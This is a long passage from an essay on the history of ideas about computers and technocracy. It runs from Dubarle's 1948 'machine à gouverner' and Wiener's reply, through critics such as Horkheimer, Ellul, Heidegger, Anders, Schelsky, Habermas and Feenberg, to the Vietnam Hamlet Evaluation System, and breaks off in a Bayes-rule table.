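*Le Monde* returned to the subject of governing machines in 1980 with an article by Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the school that trains France's senior officials. In the text that Pièces et main d'œuvre reprint, Kalfon observed that slow administration had often let people escape the regulations, and that computers were making this harder. In the merchant's terms, a slow office keeps p low. Kalfon was unsure whether people were losing a real freedom or only a convenience.

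Dubarle's dilemma has weak points. Von Neumann had proved in 1928 that in a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player can protect himself by choosing at random, in proportions that an opponent cannot exploit even if he knows them. A merchant who decides by tossing a coin gives the state no pattern to find, although the state can still catch him if it learns his decision before spring. If most merchants hold back together, the state's reserve may also be too small to bring the price down, and they then avoid the loss of 10. Since the state can ruin any one merchant but perhaps not all of them, it has an interest in keeping them apart.

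### Why Dubarle doubted it would work

Dubarle thought, "fortunately perhaps", that the governing machine was not for the very near future. He saw a serious difficulty in collecting and processing enough information quickly, and a worse one in keeping the forecasts stable, because the rules of human games change while people play. New situations and the players' reactions to each result both change the rules, sometimes very fast.

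In the merchant's case, the state may have been forecasting hoarding from orders for warehouse space. Once the merchants work this out, they store their grain in their cousins' barns instead. The state then foresees only 10% of their moves, down from 40%, and hoarding becomes profitable again. The state can look for a new sign, but the merchants will try to work that out too. Dubarle thought this might make the mechanical manipulation of human affairs completely fruitless.

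His evidence was the previous month's American presidential election. George Gallup's last poll had put the Republican, Thomas Dewey, about five points ahead of President Truman, and Truman won by more than four. This failed forecast is a weak example of changing rules. A committee of American social scientists examined the polls soon afterwards and blamed poor sampling as well as voters who decided late. A better sample might have removed part of the error without any new theory of how people react.

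A forecast can also come true even when people react to it. Suppose a published forecast of x% for Truman leads him to win (60 − 0.2x)% of the vote, because some of his supporters relax when he seems to be doing well. A forecast of 40% would be wrong, since he would get 52%, but a forecast of 50% would be right. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that when reactions change smoothly with the published figure, at least one forecast will be right even after everyone has read it. But the forecaster has to know how people react, and Dubarle's main objection was that their reactions keep changing.

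He could see only two conditions under which the forecasts would be stable. In the first, most players are unaware enough of what is going on that those who do know can exploit them. The well-informed might even organise a way to paralyse the awareness of the masses. In the second, people willingly leave decisions to one or a few leaders and grant them arbitrary privileges for the sake of a stable game. Either way, players stop adjusting to the state's moves. The merchants never learn about the warehouse orders, or they know about them and sell according to the plan anyway.

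Willing deference is much less sinister than Dubarle's article makes it sound. People accept rationing in wartime and interest rates set by a central bank, and they can withdraw their consent once the reason for it has passed. Dubarle did not consider deference with a time limit, or leaders whom the players could dismiss.

He ended by describing a century that could bring either endless turbulence or the rise of a "prodigious political Leviathan" that would make Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful state look like a pleasant joke. He saw a risk of an enormous world city in which the "statistical happiness of the masses" would be possible only through deliberate injustice, and he thought anyone who saw clearly would find it worse than hell. He called the injustice "primitive", which in French can mean original or founding, and he probably meant the arbitrary privilege on which the arrangement would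 rest.

This is an early form of the subordination claim, applied to a government that succeeds. Average satisfaction in the city is high, and the state may measure it correctly, but the city loses justice and its citizens lose their understanding of their own situation. The superfluity claim is absent, because Dubarle's state needs the merchant's grain and works to get his cooperation. It threatens people who defy the plan, whereas T4 had killed people who could offer it nothing.

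Dubarle's only proposal was that the teams working on cybernetics should take on some serious anthropologists "and perhaps a philosopher". Anthropologists and psychiatrists already attended the small conferences where Wiener and his colleagues developed the subject.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener reprinted nearly all the political part of the article in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, after a discussion of chess. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had suggested that a chess machine could be a first step towards a machine that assessed military situations and chose the best move. Wiener wrote that Dubarle's machine was the chess machine "grown up and encased in a suit of armor".

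In the revised edition of 1954, Wiener answered that the danger of the governing machine was that a person or group would use it to increase their control over everyone else. He did not fear that it would take control of humanity by itself, because it was "far too crude and imperfect" to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. He also warned that political leaders might do without the machines and rule by techniques "as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if someone had designed them mechanically. A minister who buys a computer to catch merchants is an example of the first danger, while a ministry that treats every merchant as the average merchant, entirely on paper, is an example of the second.

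Wiener called the machine crude because it could not yet take into account how widely people and situations vary. He thought it could dominate only a society in the last stages of increasing entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, which rises as the differences within a system even out. Individuals in such a society would no longer differ from one another, and Wiener considered it fortunate that people had not reached that state.

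Wiener's argument was less reassuring than it looks because he wrote "yet" and "so far", which limited it to the machines of his time. By 1960 he was warning that people might be unable to stop a machine with the wrong purpose soon enough. His argument also answers the fear of a machine ruling alone better than the fear of rulers who own one. In the merchant's case, the state can be wrong four times out of five and still get its way, and a machine far too crude to govern a country might be accurate enough for that.

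Triclot, in *Has the cyber-world become a reality?*, counts "governing machines are an illusion" among the axioms of Wiener's politics. The phrase fits Wiener's view of autonomous machines, but he also wrote in 1954 that "a sort of *machine à gouverner*" was already in operation on both sides of the Cold War. He meant game theory, applied mechanically by a "machine-like group of men" who made policy, rather than a single device. He offered little evidence about the Soviet side beyond his impression of how its government behaved.

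The 1950 first edition of the book was blunter than the revision. Nemenyi's *Robot Makes Free* quotes a passage from it about a "colossal state machine" that a secret military project was quite possibly planning for combat and domination. The historian Steve Heims, who introduced a later reprint, regretted that the revision had toned down such remarks. He noted that the revision appeared in the year of the security hearings against the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, when a publisher might well have preferred a more philosophical book.

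Wiener did not always distinguish between the machine and its owners. In May 1950 he spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before a performance of *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's play about artificial workers who exterminate humanity. He told the audience that people had to "understand man as man" or they would become the slaves of their machines. Nemenyi regards this as an exception, because he thinks Wiener consistently worried about people who use other people as if they were machines.

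Wiener had already objected in *Cybernetics* that von Neumann's completely intelligent, completely ruthless player is "an abstraction and a perversion of the facts". He argued that large numbers of clever and unprincipled people rarely play together. Usually a few knaves find many fools, and he thought a fool was about as predictable as a rat in a maze. This resembles Dubarle's condition that most players stay unaware, but Wiener was describing existing markets and politics, without computers.

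### Know-how and know-what

Americans had talked a great deal about their "know-how" since the atomic bomb. Wiener thought they had much less of what he called "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He told of a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano. Within a week or two it was clear that the man had no particular interest in the music but was fascinated by the mechanism.

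The distinction exposes a gap in Dubarle's argument. His machine finds the state's best move, but in von Neumann's theory a move can be best only relative to a table of payoffs, which somebody has to fill in before the game starts. The calculation about the merchant is the same whether the state wants his grain for hungry towns or for an army of conquest. Horkheimer had made a similar complaint about instrumental reason a few years earlier. Wiener added a practical warning. He expected people to accept a machine's decisions because they were skillful, without asking much about the principles behind them.

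Wiener described two ways in which handing decisions to a machine could go wrong. A machine that cannot learn follows its instructions literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, in which a father wishes for a sum of money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. A machine that can learn is more like the genie in the bottle, because it need not make the decisions its owners would have made. In either case, Wiener thought, people who hand a decision to a machine remain responsible for it.

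He then extended the argument to organisations. People who work in one as "cogs and levers and rods" are parts of a machine, he argued, even though they are flesh and blood. His examples were government bureaus, armies, corporations and large laboratories. People who ask the wrong questions will not get the right answers from any of these, or from a computer. Weber had compared the office to a machine thirty years earlier.

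The comparison is limited because an official, unlike a relay, can refuse an order or quietly undermine it. Some German asylum doctors saved patients from the T4 programme by exaggerating how well those patients worked. Wiener's remedy was to make more room for such people and to let information travel upwards. In the 1950 edition, he attacked organisations in which orders only travel downwards, an ideal he ascribed to fascists and to strong men in business and government. A boss whom nobody dares to contradict cannot learn what effect his instructions had.

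In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), his last book, Wiener described managers who worship gadgets and want subordinates with little initiative. He thought they liked machines partly because a device that few people understand seems objective, so they can blame it for a decision. Nemenyi notes that Wiener mentioned Adolf Eichmann in this discussion, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps.

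### The French office behind the machine

Dubarle imagined the computer as an administrator at a time when most people thought of it as a very fast calculator. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, attributes Dubarle's view to what French engineers were building. The mathematician Louis Couffignal ran the main French project, at a state laboratory founded in 1946. After visiting the American projects, he decided that their designers were taking the wrong approach. He modelled his own machine on an office of human calculators, with different parts working on different stages of a problem at the same time. He described the design as above all a problem in the "scientific organisation of work".

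Couffignal thought his machine could do without a large memory because an office passes intermediate results from desk to desk. The machine also had no stored program, and its next step could not depend on earlier results. Triclot points out that it was therefore not a computer in the modern sense. The project failed, and the laboratory abandoned it in 1952.

Triclot traces Dubarle's examples to two main sources. Wiener's book supplied the reading device for the blind, the anti-aircraft predictor and the chess machine. An article that Couffignal published in February 1948 supplied the machines for searching libraries and running postal cheques. On this reading, the world state in Dubarle's last paragraphs is Couffignal's calculating office extended to the whole planet. Triclot adds that Dubarle missed the idea that most shaped later computing, Alan Turing's universal machine, which can carry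 out any procedure written as a program.

The dates fit, and the shared examples are good evidence that Dubarle thought of computers partly as office equipment. But the examples explain how he pictured computers better than they explain his argument. The steps in his argument that lead to ruin or cooperation use the predictor, the chess machine and game theory, all of which came from America, and the postal cheques play no part in them.

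The French language may also have helped readers see politics in cybernetics. The physicist Ampère had used *cybernétique* in 1834 for the science of government, and French writers on the new field liked to point this out. Johnson shows that they also had trouble translating the English word "control", because the French *contrôle* usually means checking something afterwards. For the control of one machine by another, they often wrote *asservissement*, which also means enslavement. The mathematician Georges Guilbaud explained in his 1954 introduction to cybernetics that the master commands and the slave gets tired.

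### The split in *Esprit*

In September 1950 the Catholic-inspired monthly *Esprit* published four articles on "thinking machines". Its new editor, the critic Albert Béguin, opened with an attack called "The age of robots". Béguin was the literary executor of the novelist Georges Bernanos, who had written a book against the rule of machines. Building on Dubarle's 1948 article, he feared an inhuman city, a world out of Kafka, where "the only joy would be to see that everything works well". He blamed a "race of technocrats" who claimed to lead societies by no law but measurable efficiency and statistics.

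Dubarle wrote for the same issue but did not adopt his view. Triclot reports that Dubarle now said books and articles had led people to expect a rational government of human affairs, when the means for it had hardly begun to exist. "We have time ahead of us to think about it," he wrote. The other two contributors, Guilbaud and the physician Paul Chauchard, also thought that people had promised far too much in the name of cybernetics.

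Triclot thinks people stopped imagining computers as governing machines at this point. Dubarle had changed his tone more than his opinion, since he had already written in 1948 that a governing machine was some way off. He later moved closer to the people who wanted to apply mathematics to decisions, and by the early 1960s he was attending Guilbaud's seminar on the mathematical study of political and strategic problems.

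Dubarle and Béguin were also answering different questions. Dubarle asked what the science could do, and he was right about that. In 1950 nobody could forecast a national economy well enough to corner its merchants, and the main French computer project would fail two years later. Béguin asked what certain officials wanted to do and what they thought counted as a good reason. Wiener's reply to Dubarle suggests why the state of the machines could not settle that question. A technocrat who accepts only measurable efficiency does not need a computer to leave justice out of his decisions. However, Béguin named no decision that such people had taken and no person it had harmed, so his readers had little to test.

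The charge continued into the 1960s, after the quarrel had ended. Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, reports that the radical writer Raoul Vaneigem denounced the "cybernetician scum" and the philosopher Henri Lefebvre described a new human type, the "cybernanthrope", who admires machines and manages his own life by their standards.

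## Philosophers against calculating reason (1944–1970)

Béguin had accused certain French officials of caring only about efficiency. Between 1944 and 1970, several philosophers and sociologists, most of them German, made a similar charge against all of modern society. If they were right, replacing the officials would not help, because their successors would reason the same way. These writers disagreed about the cause, but most assumed that when people judge by efficiency, there is only one answer and nobody has anything left to decide.

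### Horkheimer and Adorno on ends and means

Horkheimer lost his post in Frankfurt when the Nazis came to power, and he moved his research institute to New York. In 1941, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*, he moved to the Los Angeles area, where he and the philosopher Theodor Adorno wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. It appeared in a small edition in 1944 and as a published book in 1947. In *End of Reason*, an essay from the early 1940s, Horkheimer had already described instrumental reason as no less necessary in modern war than in business.

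Something is reasonable in this sense if it is good for something else. A bridge is reasonable because it leads to the market, and going to market is reasonable because people need food. The chain has to stop at some aim that serves nothing further, and nobody can give a reason for or against that aim, even if it is justice. Horkheimer applied this to a powerful group that finds dictatorship useful and has a real chance to set one up. By this reasoning, its members "would simply be foolish not to take it", and an opponent could only warn them that the coup might damage their own interests.

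*Dialectic of Enlightenment* also gives a history of calculating reason. It argues that people learned to calculate to free themselves from their fear of nature and the gods. Dismissing whatever they could not calculate helped them overcome superstition, but they eventually dismissed justice for the same reason. The book's best-known example comes from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus stops his sailors' ears with wax so that they keep rowing without hearing the Sirens, and has them tie him to the mast so that he can hear the song but not act on it. He escapes the danger only by controlling himself and his men.

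Ordinary practical reasoning can criticise aims better than Horkheimer allowed. The American philosopher John Dewey, whom Horkheimer criticised, held that people revise their aims when they learn the consequences of the means. Residents who want a motorway may change their minds when they learn which streets their town would lose. But this works only where the people who choose the aim also suffer the harm, and Horkheimer's would-be dictators expect others to suffer it.

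Jürgen Habermas, Adorno's former assistant, later raised probably the most serious objection. If reason has become only a tool of domination, then so has the reasoning in the book, and readers have no grounds to believe it. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) replies that the two men wanted their critique to prepare "a positive conception of enlightenment", and that Adorno complained of too little rationality, because the means were highly calculated but served no rational goal. That is a fair account of their intentions, but they never wrote the sequel they planned to explain the positive conception.

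Lübbe (1998), in *Technokratie. Politische und wirtschaftliche Schicksale einer philosophischen Idee*, objected on historical grounds that engineers who ignored ends were not typical of the totalitarian regimes. In his view, the great technocrats were people who planned to improve the world according to an ideology. The reasons the T4 killings began support his view, but the statistician who compiled the Hartheim register comes close to the type Horkheimer described.

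### Ellul on methods that nobody chooses

Jacques Ellul, a historian of law at Bordeaux and a Protestant lay theologian, published *La Technique* in 1954. It appeared in English as *The Technological Society* in 1964, and its admirers included Aldous Huxley and the bomber Theodore Kaczynski. Ellul used "technique" to mean all rationally developed methods, in every field of activity, that are the most efficient available at the time. *The Sociology of Technique* defines it more narrowly as an organisation's rational and most efficient way of reaching its goals. Both definitions cover filing systems and advertising campaigns as well as steam engines.

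Ellul thought it obvious that modern technique is rational and artificial. He spent more time on these other features:

| Feature | What Ellul meant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatism | The most efficient method displaces the others without anyone weighing them up | Surgeons adopt an operation once it becomes possible and works better |
| Self-augmentation | Many small improvements by unknown people add up, and each raises problems that call for more technique | Thousands of mechanics gradually improve an engine |
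| Unity | Techniques share one character, so people cannot keep the good uses and drop the bad | Police who want to catch every criminal end up watching everyone |
| Linkage | One technique makes another necessary | Faster looms caused a shortage of thread, which led to spinning machines |
| Universality | Technique spreads to every country and every activity | Sport and child-rearing acquire experts |
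| Autonomy | Morality, politics and economics do not set its direction | An army adopts the better weapon whatever its chaplains think |

Ellul's argument rests mostly on automatism. People compare methods by measuring their results, and Ellul remarked that nobody has a personal choice about whether four is more than three. A firm that keeps the less efficient method goes bankrupt and an army that keeps it loses the war, so the more efficient method is soon the only one in use. This can happen even if everyone involved would have preferred the old method.

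Ellul gave several reasons for thinking that politics could not steer the process. Ministers depend on experts, and once the experts have done their work, usually only one solution looks reasonable. A minister who rejects it will take the blame if things go wrong. States compete, so each has to match its rivals' methods. Voters know too little to judge, and governments shape their opinions with propaganda, which is itself a technique. In *The Technological System* (1977), he added that the system lacks feedback, because people repair the damage with further techniques instead of changing what caused it. For instance, a town builds a treatment plant downstream of a polluting factory, and the factory keeps polluting.

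Critics have often charged Ellul with technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Austria is a good test of this view. In 1978 it had a finished and paid-for nuclear power station at Zwentendorf on the Danube, backed by the government and most of industry. The government called a referendum, just over half of the voters rejected the experts' solution, and the station never produced any electricity.

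Ellul had already answered such cases in his foreword to the American edition, where he wrote that he was describing what would happen if people failed to act, and that they might yet wake up and change course. He was therefore not a determinist in the strictest sense. But this also means that no single refusal can refute him, and he did not explain how many refusals it would take to do so.

### Heidegger on people as stock

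Ellul wanted people to resist, but Martin Heidegger, one of the most influential German philosophers of the century, thought that trying to master technology was part of the problem. He had joined the Nazi party in 1933, and after the war the French occupation authorities barred him from teaching for several years. In November 1953 he lectured in Munich in a series whose other speakers included the physicist Werner Heisenberg and the theologian Romano Guardini.

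In *The Question Concerning Technology*, the published version of that lecture, Heidegger called the ordinary view of technology as a means to an end correct, but thought it missed the essential point. He argued that things always appear to people as something, as a tree may appear as shade, timber or a sacred place. Modern technology is a way of seeing everything, including people, as "standing-reserve", meaning stock kept ready for use. This way of seeing hides both the alternatives to it and the fact that it is only one way among several. On this account, better management cannot help, because managing things means treating them as stock.

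Heidegger's main example was the Rhine. An old wooden bridge crossed the river and left it as it was, but a hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. He saw people treated the same way in the phrase "human resources" and in talk of a clinic's "supply" of patients. He called this way of seeing *Gestell*, translated as Enframing, and insisted that it is "nothing on the order of a machine". Officials in a ministry with no computers could therefore still see everything in this way.

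When the magazine *Der Spiegel* asked Heidegger in 1966 what was taking the place of philosophy, he answered "cybernetics". In a lecture two years earlier, he had argued that psychology, sociology and other sciences had broken away from philosophy one after another, and that cybernetics was now uniting them because it describes everything from a cell to a society as a process that can be steered through information. In his view, cyberneticists never ask what it means for something to exist, as philosophers used to, because they already assume that to exist is to be controllable.

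This argument ignores the most important differences. In a 1949 lecture, Heidegger said that mechanised agriculture was "in essence the same" as the production of corpses in gax chambers. A hospital planning its beds and a T4 office selecting patients for death both treat patients as entries on a list. The patients need to know which of the two is keeping the list, and Heidegger's account does not help them tell. He also wrote that ordering the world as stock is "no merely human doing", so no ruling group or office has to answer for it.

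Plunkett (2024) calls the totalising character of this world only "purported", and everyday life supports his caution. A hospital manager who plans by the number of beds may spend the evening at her mother's hospital bedside, and she does not see her mother as stock. Heidegger considered a similar objection, that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and answered that it is now an attraction to which the holiday industry sends tour groups. His answer works for the river, but there is no obvious equivalent for the manager's mother.

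### Anders on the shame of being born

Günther Anders studied with Heidegger and was Arendt's first husband. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Martin Heidegger and Günther Anders on Technology* (2019) calls human obsolescence the centre of his life's work. He published the first volume of *The Obsolescence of the Human* in German in 1956. Against the Current (2026) reviewed Christopher John Müller's English translation and linked much of the new interest in Anders to AI, robots and high-tech war.

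The book opens with a visit to an exhibition of machines in California in 1942. Anders noticed that his companion lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed to bring such clumsy tools near such perfect ones. Anders called this Promethean shame, after the Titan who gave people fire. He reasoned that people judge themselves by the best things around them, which in an industrial society are machines. Engineers design a machine for its purpose, improve it every year and replace it with an identical copy when it breaks. Nobody designed the human body, and a person has no spare when it dies. People who judge themselves by machines will therefore think they are badly made, and will try to adapt to machines or leave decisions to them.

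This comes closer to the superfluity claim than anything in Horkheimer or Heidegger, though Anders was describing how people see themselves, not whether anyone will employ them. According to Political Theology Network's *Promethean Speculations*, he had already called the human being "superfluous in the world" in his early writings. He meant that people, unlike animals, are born unfinished and undetermined.

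Anders also described a gap between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people, which is more than anyone can mourn. An official who changes one figure in a benefits formula may likewise cut the income of a hundred thousand households, though she can picture only a few of them.

His example of a decision handed to a machine came from the Korean War. He wrote that when General Douglas MacArthur proposed steps that might have led to a third world war, his superiors took the decision away from him and gave it to an "electric brain", which calculated that such a war would not be worthwhile. The records of MacArthur's dismissal in April 1951 show instead that President Truman talked to his senior advisers for several days and then signed the order. The essay *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* lists exaggeration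 among his methods, and here it seems to have taken him far from the facts.

Chess is a better test of the shame Anders described. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today any phone can do the same. If Anders was right, human players should have become an embarrassment, yet chess has grown more popular and spectators still follow the human champions. Players do check their games with a program, though, and seldom disagree with it. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* observes that people also defer almost automatically to spell checkers and ChatGPT. People do defer to machines, as Anders expected, but they can do so without being ashamed of themselves.

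### Schelsky's state in which nobody rules

The sociologist Arnold Gehlen also thought of human beings as unfinished, but he drew the conservative conclusion that they need technology and firm institutions to make up for what they lack. His younger colleague Helmut Schelsky carried the idea into political theory. By then West Germans had been arguing about technocracy for some years. Frisch (1955) observed in *Nach dem Kapitalismus* that people mostly used "technocrat" disparagingly, for someone with a very narrow horizon outside his own profession.

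Schelsky gave his lecture on 15 March 1961. Haring, in *Herrschaft der Experten oder Herrschaft des Sachzwangs*, quotes it at length and shows that it differs from older plans for rule by experts, because Schelsky was describing a state in which even the experts have nothing to decide. His argument has four premises:

1. Engineers break a task down into its smallest elements and recombine them for the greatest effect, so their work tends towards a single best way of doing each thing.
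2. People now apply this method to society and the mind as well as to materials.
3. Every technical success creates new social and psychological problems, and these also allow only technical solutions.
4. Where science has found the single best solution, no choice remains.

Schelsky concluded that better science leaves less room for political decisions. In the technical state he described, a statesman becomes an analyst and planner who carries out what the facts require. Parliament checks that the statesman has the facts right, and the people become an "object" of the state's techniques. Politicians still have to win public support for the necessary measures, but only while the technical state remains imperfect. "Here nobody 'rules' any more," Schelsky said; there is only an apparatus that needs proper operation. He thought such a state would take away the substance of democracy without opposing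 it, and that the old institutions could remain as empty shells.

Haring notes that Schelsky avoided the word "technocracy" because he thought nobody was ruling. She also considers it misleading to say that he believed in a technology independent of people. He held that people make the constraints and then have to obey them. He did not claim that West Germany had reached this condition in 1961, and he complained that interest groups still ran much of the state.

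Greven (1987), in *"Technischer Staat" als Ideologie und Utopie*, disputed the premise that there is a single best way. He argued that even simple technical problems have several solutions, and that what people call the best is often just the most profitable under existing conditions. Engineers can compare two engines by their efficiency, but efficiency gives no common measure to citizens who disagree about values. Technology also had not ended the conflict over who gets scarce goods. Lenin had expected it to do so eventually by creating abundance, which he summed up as Soviet power plus electricity, but Schelsky offered no such argument. Greven used the example of the private car, which he said became dominant through a mixture of social preferences and political decisions rather than technical necessity.

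Haferkamp (1987), in *Technischer Staat und neue soziale Kontrolle*, compared Schelsky's thesis with twenty-five years of West German politics. If Schelsky was right, governments should have relied increasingly on science, and citizens should have become quieter. Haferkamp found that the conservative government of the 1980s argued openly from ideology, and that there was far more protest and crime in 1986 than in 1961. Horst Herold, who ran the federal criminal police from 1971 to 1981, had wanted computers to analyse all of the country's roughly 15 million criminal files continuously and to turn the results into policy, but he never achieved this. In 1983 the Constitutional Court struck down parts of the national census law. Some of Haferkamp's evidence is impressionistic, but the court's ruling is a clear case of a legal norm overriding an administrative plan.

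Greven thought the idea stayed popular because it suited politicians. They could protect a choice made for particular interests from criticism by presenting it as the only objectively correct one. Most citizens felt the effects of decisions they had not been consulted on, so they readily believed that no one had made those decisions.

### Marcuse and Habermas on hidden choices

Herbert Marcuse, another member of Horkheimer's institute and a former student of Heidegger, thought somebody was ruling after all. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) and a lecture on Weber the same year, he argued that technical reasoning is reasoning about how to control things. The people who pay for machines decide their purposes, and engineers build those purposes into the machines. An assembly line holds workers to a pace they did not choose, as a foreman would. Because the system also supplies cars and television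 sets, most people accept it as rational. Marcuse concluded that technology is itself domination, whatever people later use it for.

Habermas replied in 1968 with the essay *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*, which he dedicated to Marcuse on his seventieth birthday. He summarised Marcuse as claiming that people were accepting a form of unadmitted political domination in the name of rationality. He agreed that this was happening but rejected the explanation that technology itself was domination. If it were, a free society would need a different technology. Marcuse had hinted at a science that would treat nature as a partner, but Habermas could not see what that would be. Following Gehlen, he argued that tools extend the human hand, eye and brain, so people will need roughly the same kind of technology for as long as they have to work to live.

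Habermas instead distinguished work from interaction. Work, in his sense, follows technical rules, which are valid if they succeed. A farmer who breaks one by sowing too late gets a poor harvest. Interaction follows norms, which are valid because people recognise them as binding. If the same farmer breaks an agreement to share water, his crop may still do well, but his neighbours will hold him to account. Better knowledge improves work, but norms improve only when the people who have to live by them can discuss them freely, without anyone dominating the discussion.

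Technocracy, on this account, is the mistake of treating a question about norms as a question about work. Suppose a government wants to raise the pension age. An actuary can calculate what each age would cost, but not what the young owe the old. A minister who announces that the figures leave no alternative is acting as if the calculation settled both questions. Habermas thought modern governments had a strong motive to do this. They had taken responsibility for keeping the economy stable and needed people's loyalty for that, but public debate about the aims would get in the way. He called the result an ideology that is harder to attack than older ones, because it doesn't promise a just society that people could compare with their own.

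Habermas separates work from norms too neatly. A factory is a workplace, but its hours, safety and chain of command also depend on norms. By treating technology only as a matter of success, he left the design of machines to engineers, even though Marcuse's best-supported argument was about that design.

The American writer Lewis Mumford argued that the first great machine was made entirely of people. In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970), he used the word "megamachine" for the organisation of labourers, officials and priests that built the Egyptian pyramids, and claimed that modern states were rebuilding it with computers and nuclear weapons. The comparison supports Wiener's point that people can become parts of a machine. But Mumford imagined the builders as standard, interchangeable parts, and later finds at Giza do not fit this picture very well. The gangs left graffiti with names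 such as "Friends of Khufu", and archaeologists have found remains of the bread and beef they ate.

### Whether efficiency leaves only one answer

The American philosopher Andrew Feenberg, a student of Marcuse, has spent much of his career disputing the premise that technology has a single best way. He argues that technical considerations usually leave several workable designs, and social interests decide among them. Engineers then write the chosen design into standards and textbooks, and the next generation takes it for a technical necessity. People looking back see a straight line of progress because they have forgotten the alternatives.

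One of his cases is the American steamboat boiler. Between the 1810s and 1852, boiler explosions killed or injured some 5,000 people. Engineers knew that thicker walls and better safety valves would prevent many of the explosions, but these cost more. Owners kept buying cheap boilers, and passengers still travelled on their boats. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, with inspectors and compulsory pressure tests. Explosions continued, including one on the *Sultana* that killed more than 1,100 people in 1865. But over time engineers stopped seeing the safety rules as a political imposition and came to regard safety as part of what made a boiler a proper one.

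A hypothetical example shows what happened to efficiency in the process. A thin boiler costs $2,000 a year and has a 2% yearly chance of exploding, while a thick one costs $3,000 and has a 0.2% chance. An explosion destroys a boat worth $30,000 and kills twenty people.

| Per year | Thin boiler | Thick boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the boiler | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Average loss from destroyed boats | 600 | 60 |
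| Owner's total | 2,600 | 3,060 |
| Average number of deaths | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Total if the owner pays 2,000 for each death | 3,400 | 3,140 |

The thin boiler is more efficient if deaths cost the owner nothing, and the thick one is more efficient if each death costs him more than about $1,280. Both calculations are correct. Ellul was right that people can't choose whether 3,060 is more than 2,600, but the owner's costs include the deaths only if someone decides to count them.

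Ellul still has a serious, though narrower, argument. If one design is cheaper, safer and lighter than another, the choice needs no debate. Even when each design has some advantages, an owner who buys the thick boiler on his own has to charge more than his rivals and may go out of business. Congress could choose because its law bound all the owners at once. No legislature can bind rival states this way, so Ellul's argument is strongest for weapons, although governments did agree in 1972 to ban biological ones.

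Schelsky's premise that there is a single best solution holds up less well, because which boiler is best depends on who pays for the deaths. His lecture does describe how politicians like to present their decisions, which is roughly how Greven and Habermas read it. Marcuse was right that the thin boiler embodied the owners' interests. But the same engineering also produced the thick one, which counts against his claim that technical rationality is itself domination.

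Horkheimer was right that calculation cannot supply the figure of 2,000 dollars, because the result depends on that figure. But Americans argued about passenger safety for more than thirty years and then changed the law, so they could still criticise the owners' goal. The gap Anders described can't be blamed on computers either, since an owner who looked only at his accounts never had to imagine the twenty people on the deck.

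Feenberg's case does not really refute Heidegger, who could point out that even the safer column records the passengers as 0.04 deaths a year. But if everyone had seen passengers only as stock, it is hard to see why anyone would have campaigned for the law. Habermas's distinction still holds between kinds of question, but the steamboats show that the same boiler wall can raise both the technical question of how much pressure it can bear at a given thickness and the non-technical question of how much risk an owner may impose on his passengers.

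## Attempts to govern by computer in the 1960s and 1970s

The philosophers took most of their examples from rivers, assembly lines and ministries without computers. While they were writing, officials in Washington tried to use computers to manage a war, officials in New York a fire service, and officials in Moscow and Santiago their national economies. The Soviet network never ran, but the other three projects lasted long enough to show what officials did with the results.

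### Grading the hamlets of South Vietnam

Robert McNamara, the president of the Ford Motor Company, became US Secretary of Defense in 1961 and brought in analysts from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the air force. Their method, systems analysis, was to state a goal, list ways of reaching it and compare what each would cost and achieve. It suited a choice between missiles and bombers, since both were supposed to destroy the same targets. It suited the war in Vietnam less well, because the Americans never agreed whether their goal of "pacification" meant controlling the villagers or winning their loyalty.

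In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a way to measure pacification. According to Young's *Computing War Narratives* (2017), the agency devised a system on a Wednesday and McNamara approved it that Friday. The resulting Hamlet Evaluation System began operating in January 1967. Every month, American district advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets from A (secure) to E (contested) on eighteen points of security and development. A computer in Saigon compiled the grades into about 90,000 pages of data and reports a month.

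The army hired a consulting firm, Simulmatics, to find out how far it could rely on the grades. For the *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) sent Saigon students to interview 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. They converted the answers into grades and calculated the correlation between these and the advisers' grades. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of grades rose and fell together exactly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

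| Whose grades, compared with the advisers' | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs, security | 0.53 |
| Hamlet chiefs, development | 0.30 |
| Hamlet chiefs, overall | 0.35 |
| Villagers, overall | 0.07 |

The advisers' grades were within one letter of the villagers' in 68.9% of hamlets, barely more than the 66.8% expected by chance. An adviser's grade therefore gave almost no information about how villagers saw their own hamlet.

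Pool and colleagues still judged the system "basically sound". They found reasonable agreement on security and no sign that advisers inflated their grades to please their superiors. But three quarters of the advisers named the Vietnamese district chief as a source, and almost half named village and hamlet chiefs, so advisers may sometimes have agreed with the hamlet chiefs only because they had listened to them. More than half of the advisers had no training in Vietnamese. It was too dangerous for the students to visit hamlets graded E or under Viet Cong control.

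In 1969 the Americans introduced a revised version meant to be objective. Advisers and their staff now answered 169 factual questions, and the computer calculated the grade with Bayes's rule, a formula for updating probabilities from new evidence. This invented example uses one question, whether the hamlet chief sleeps at home, and the answer is yes. The computer starts by treating all five grades as equally likely.

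| Grade | Points | Chance of a "yes" in such a hamlet | Probability of the grade after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| B | 4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| D | 2 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
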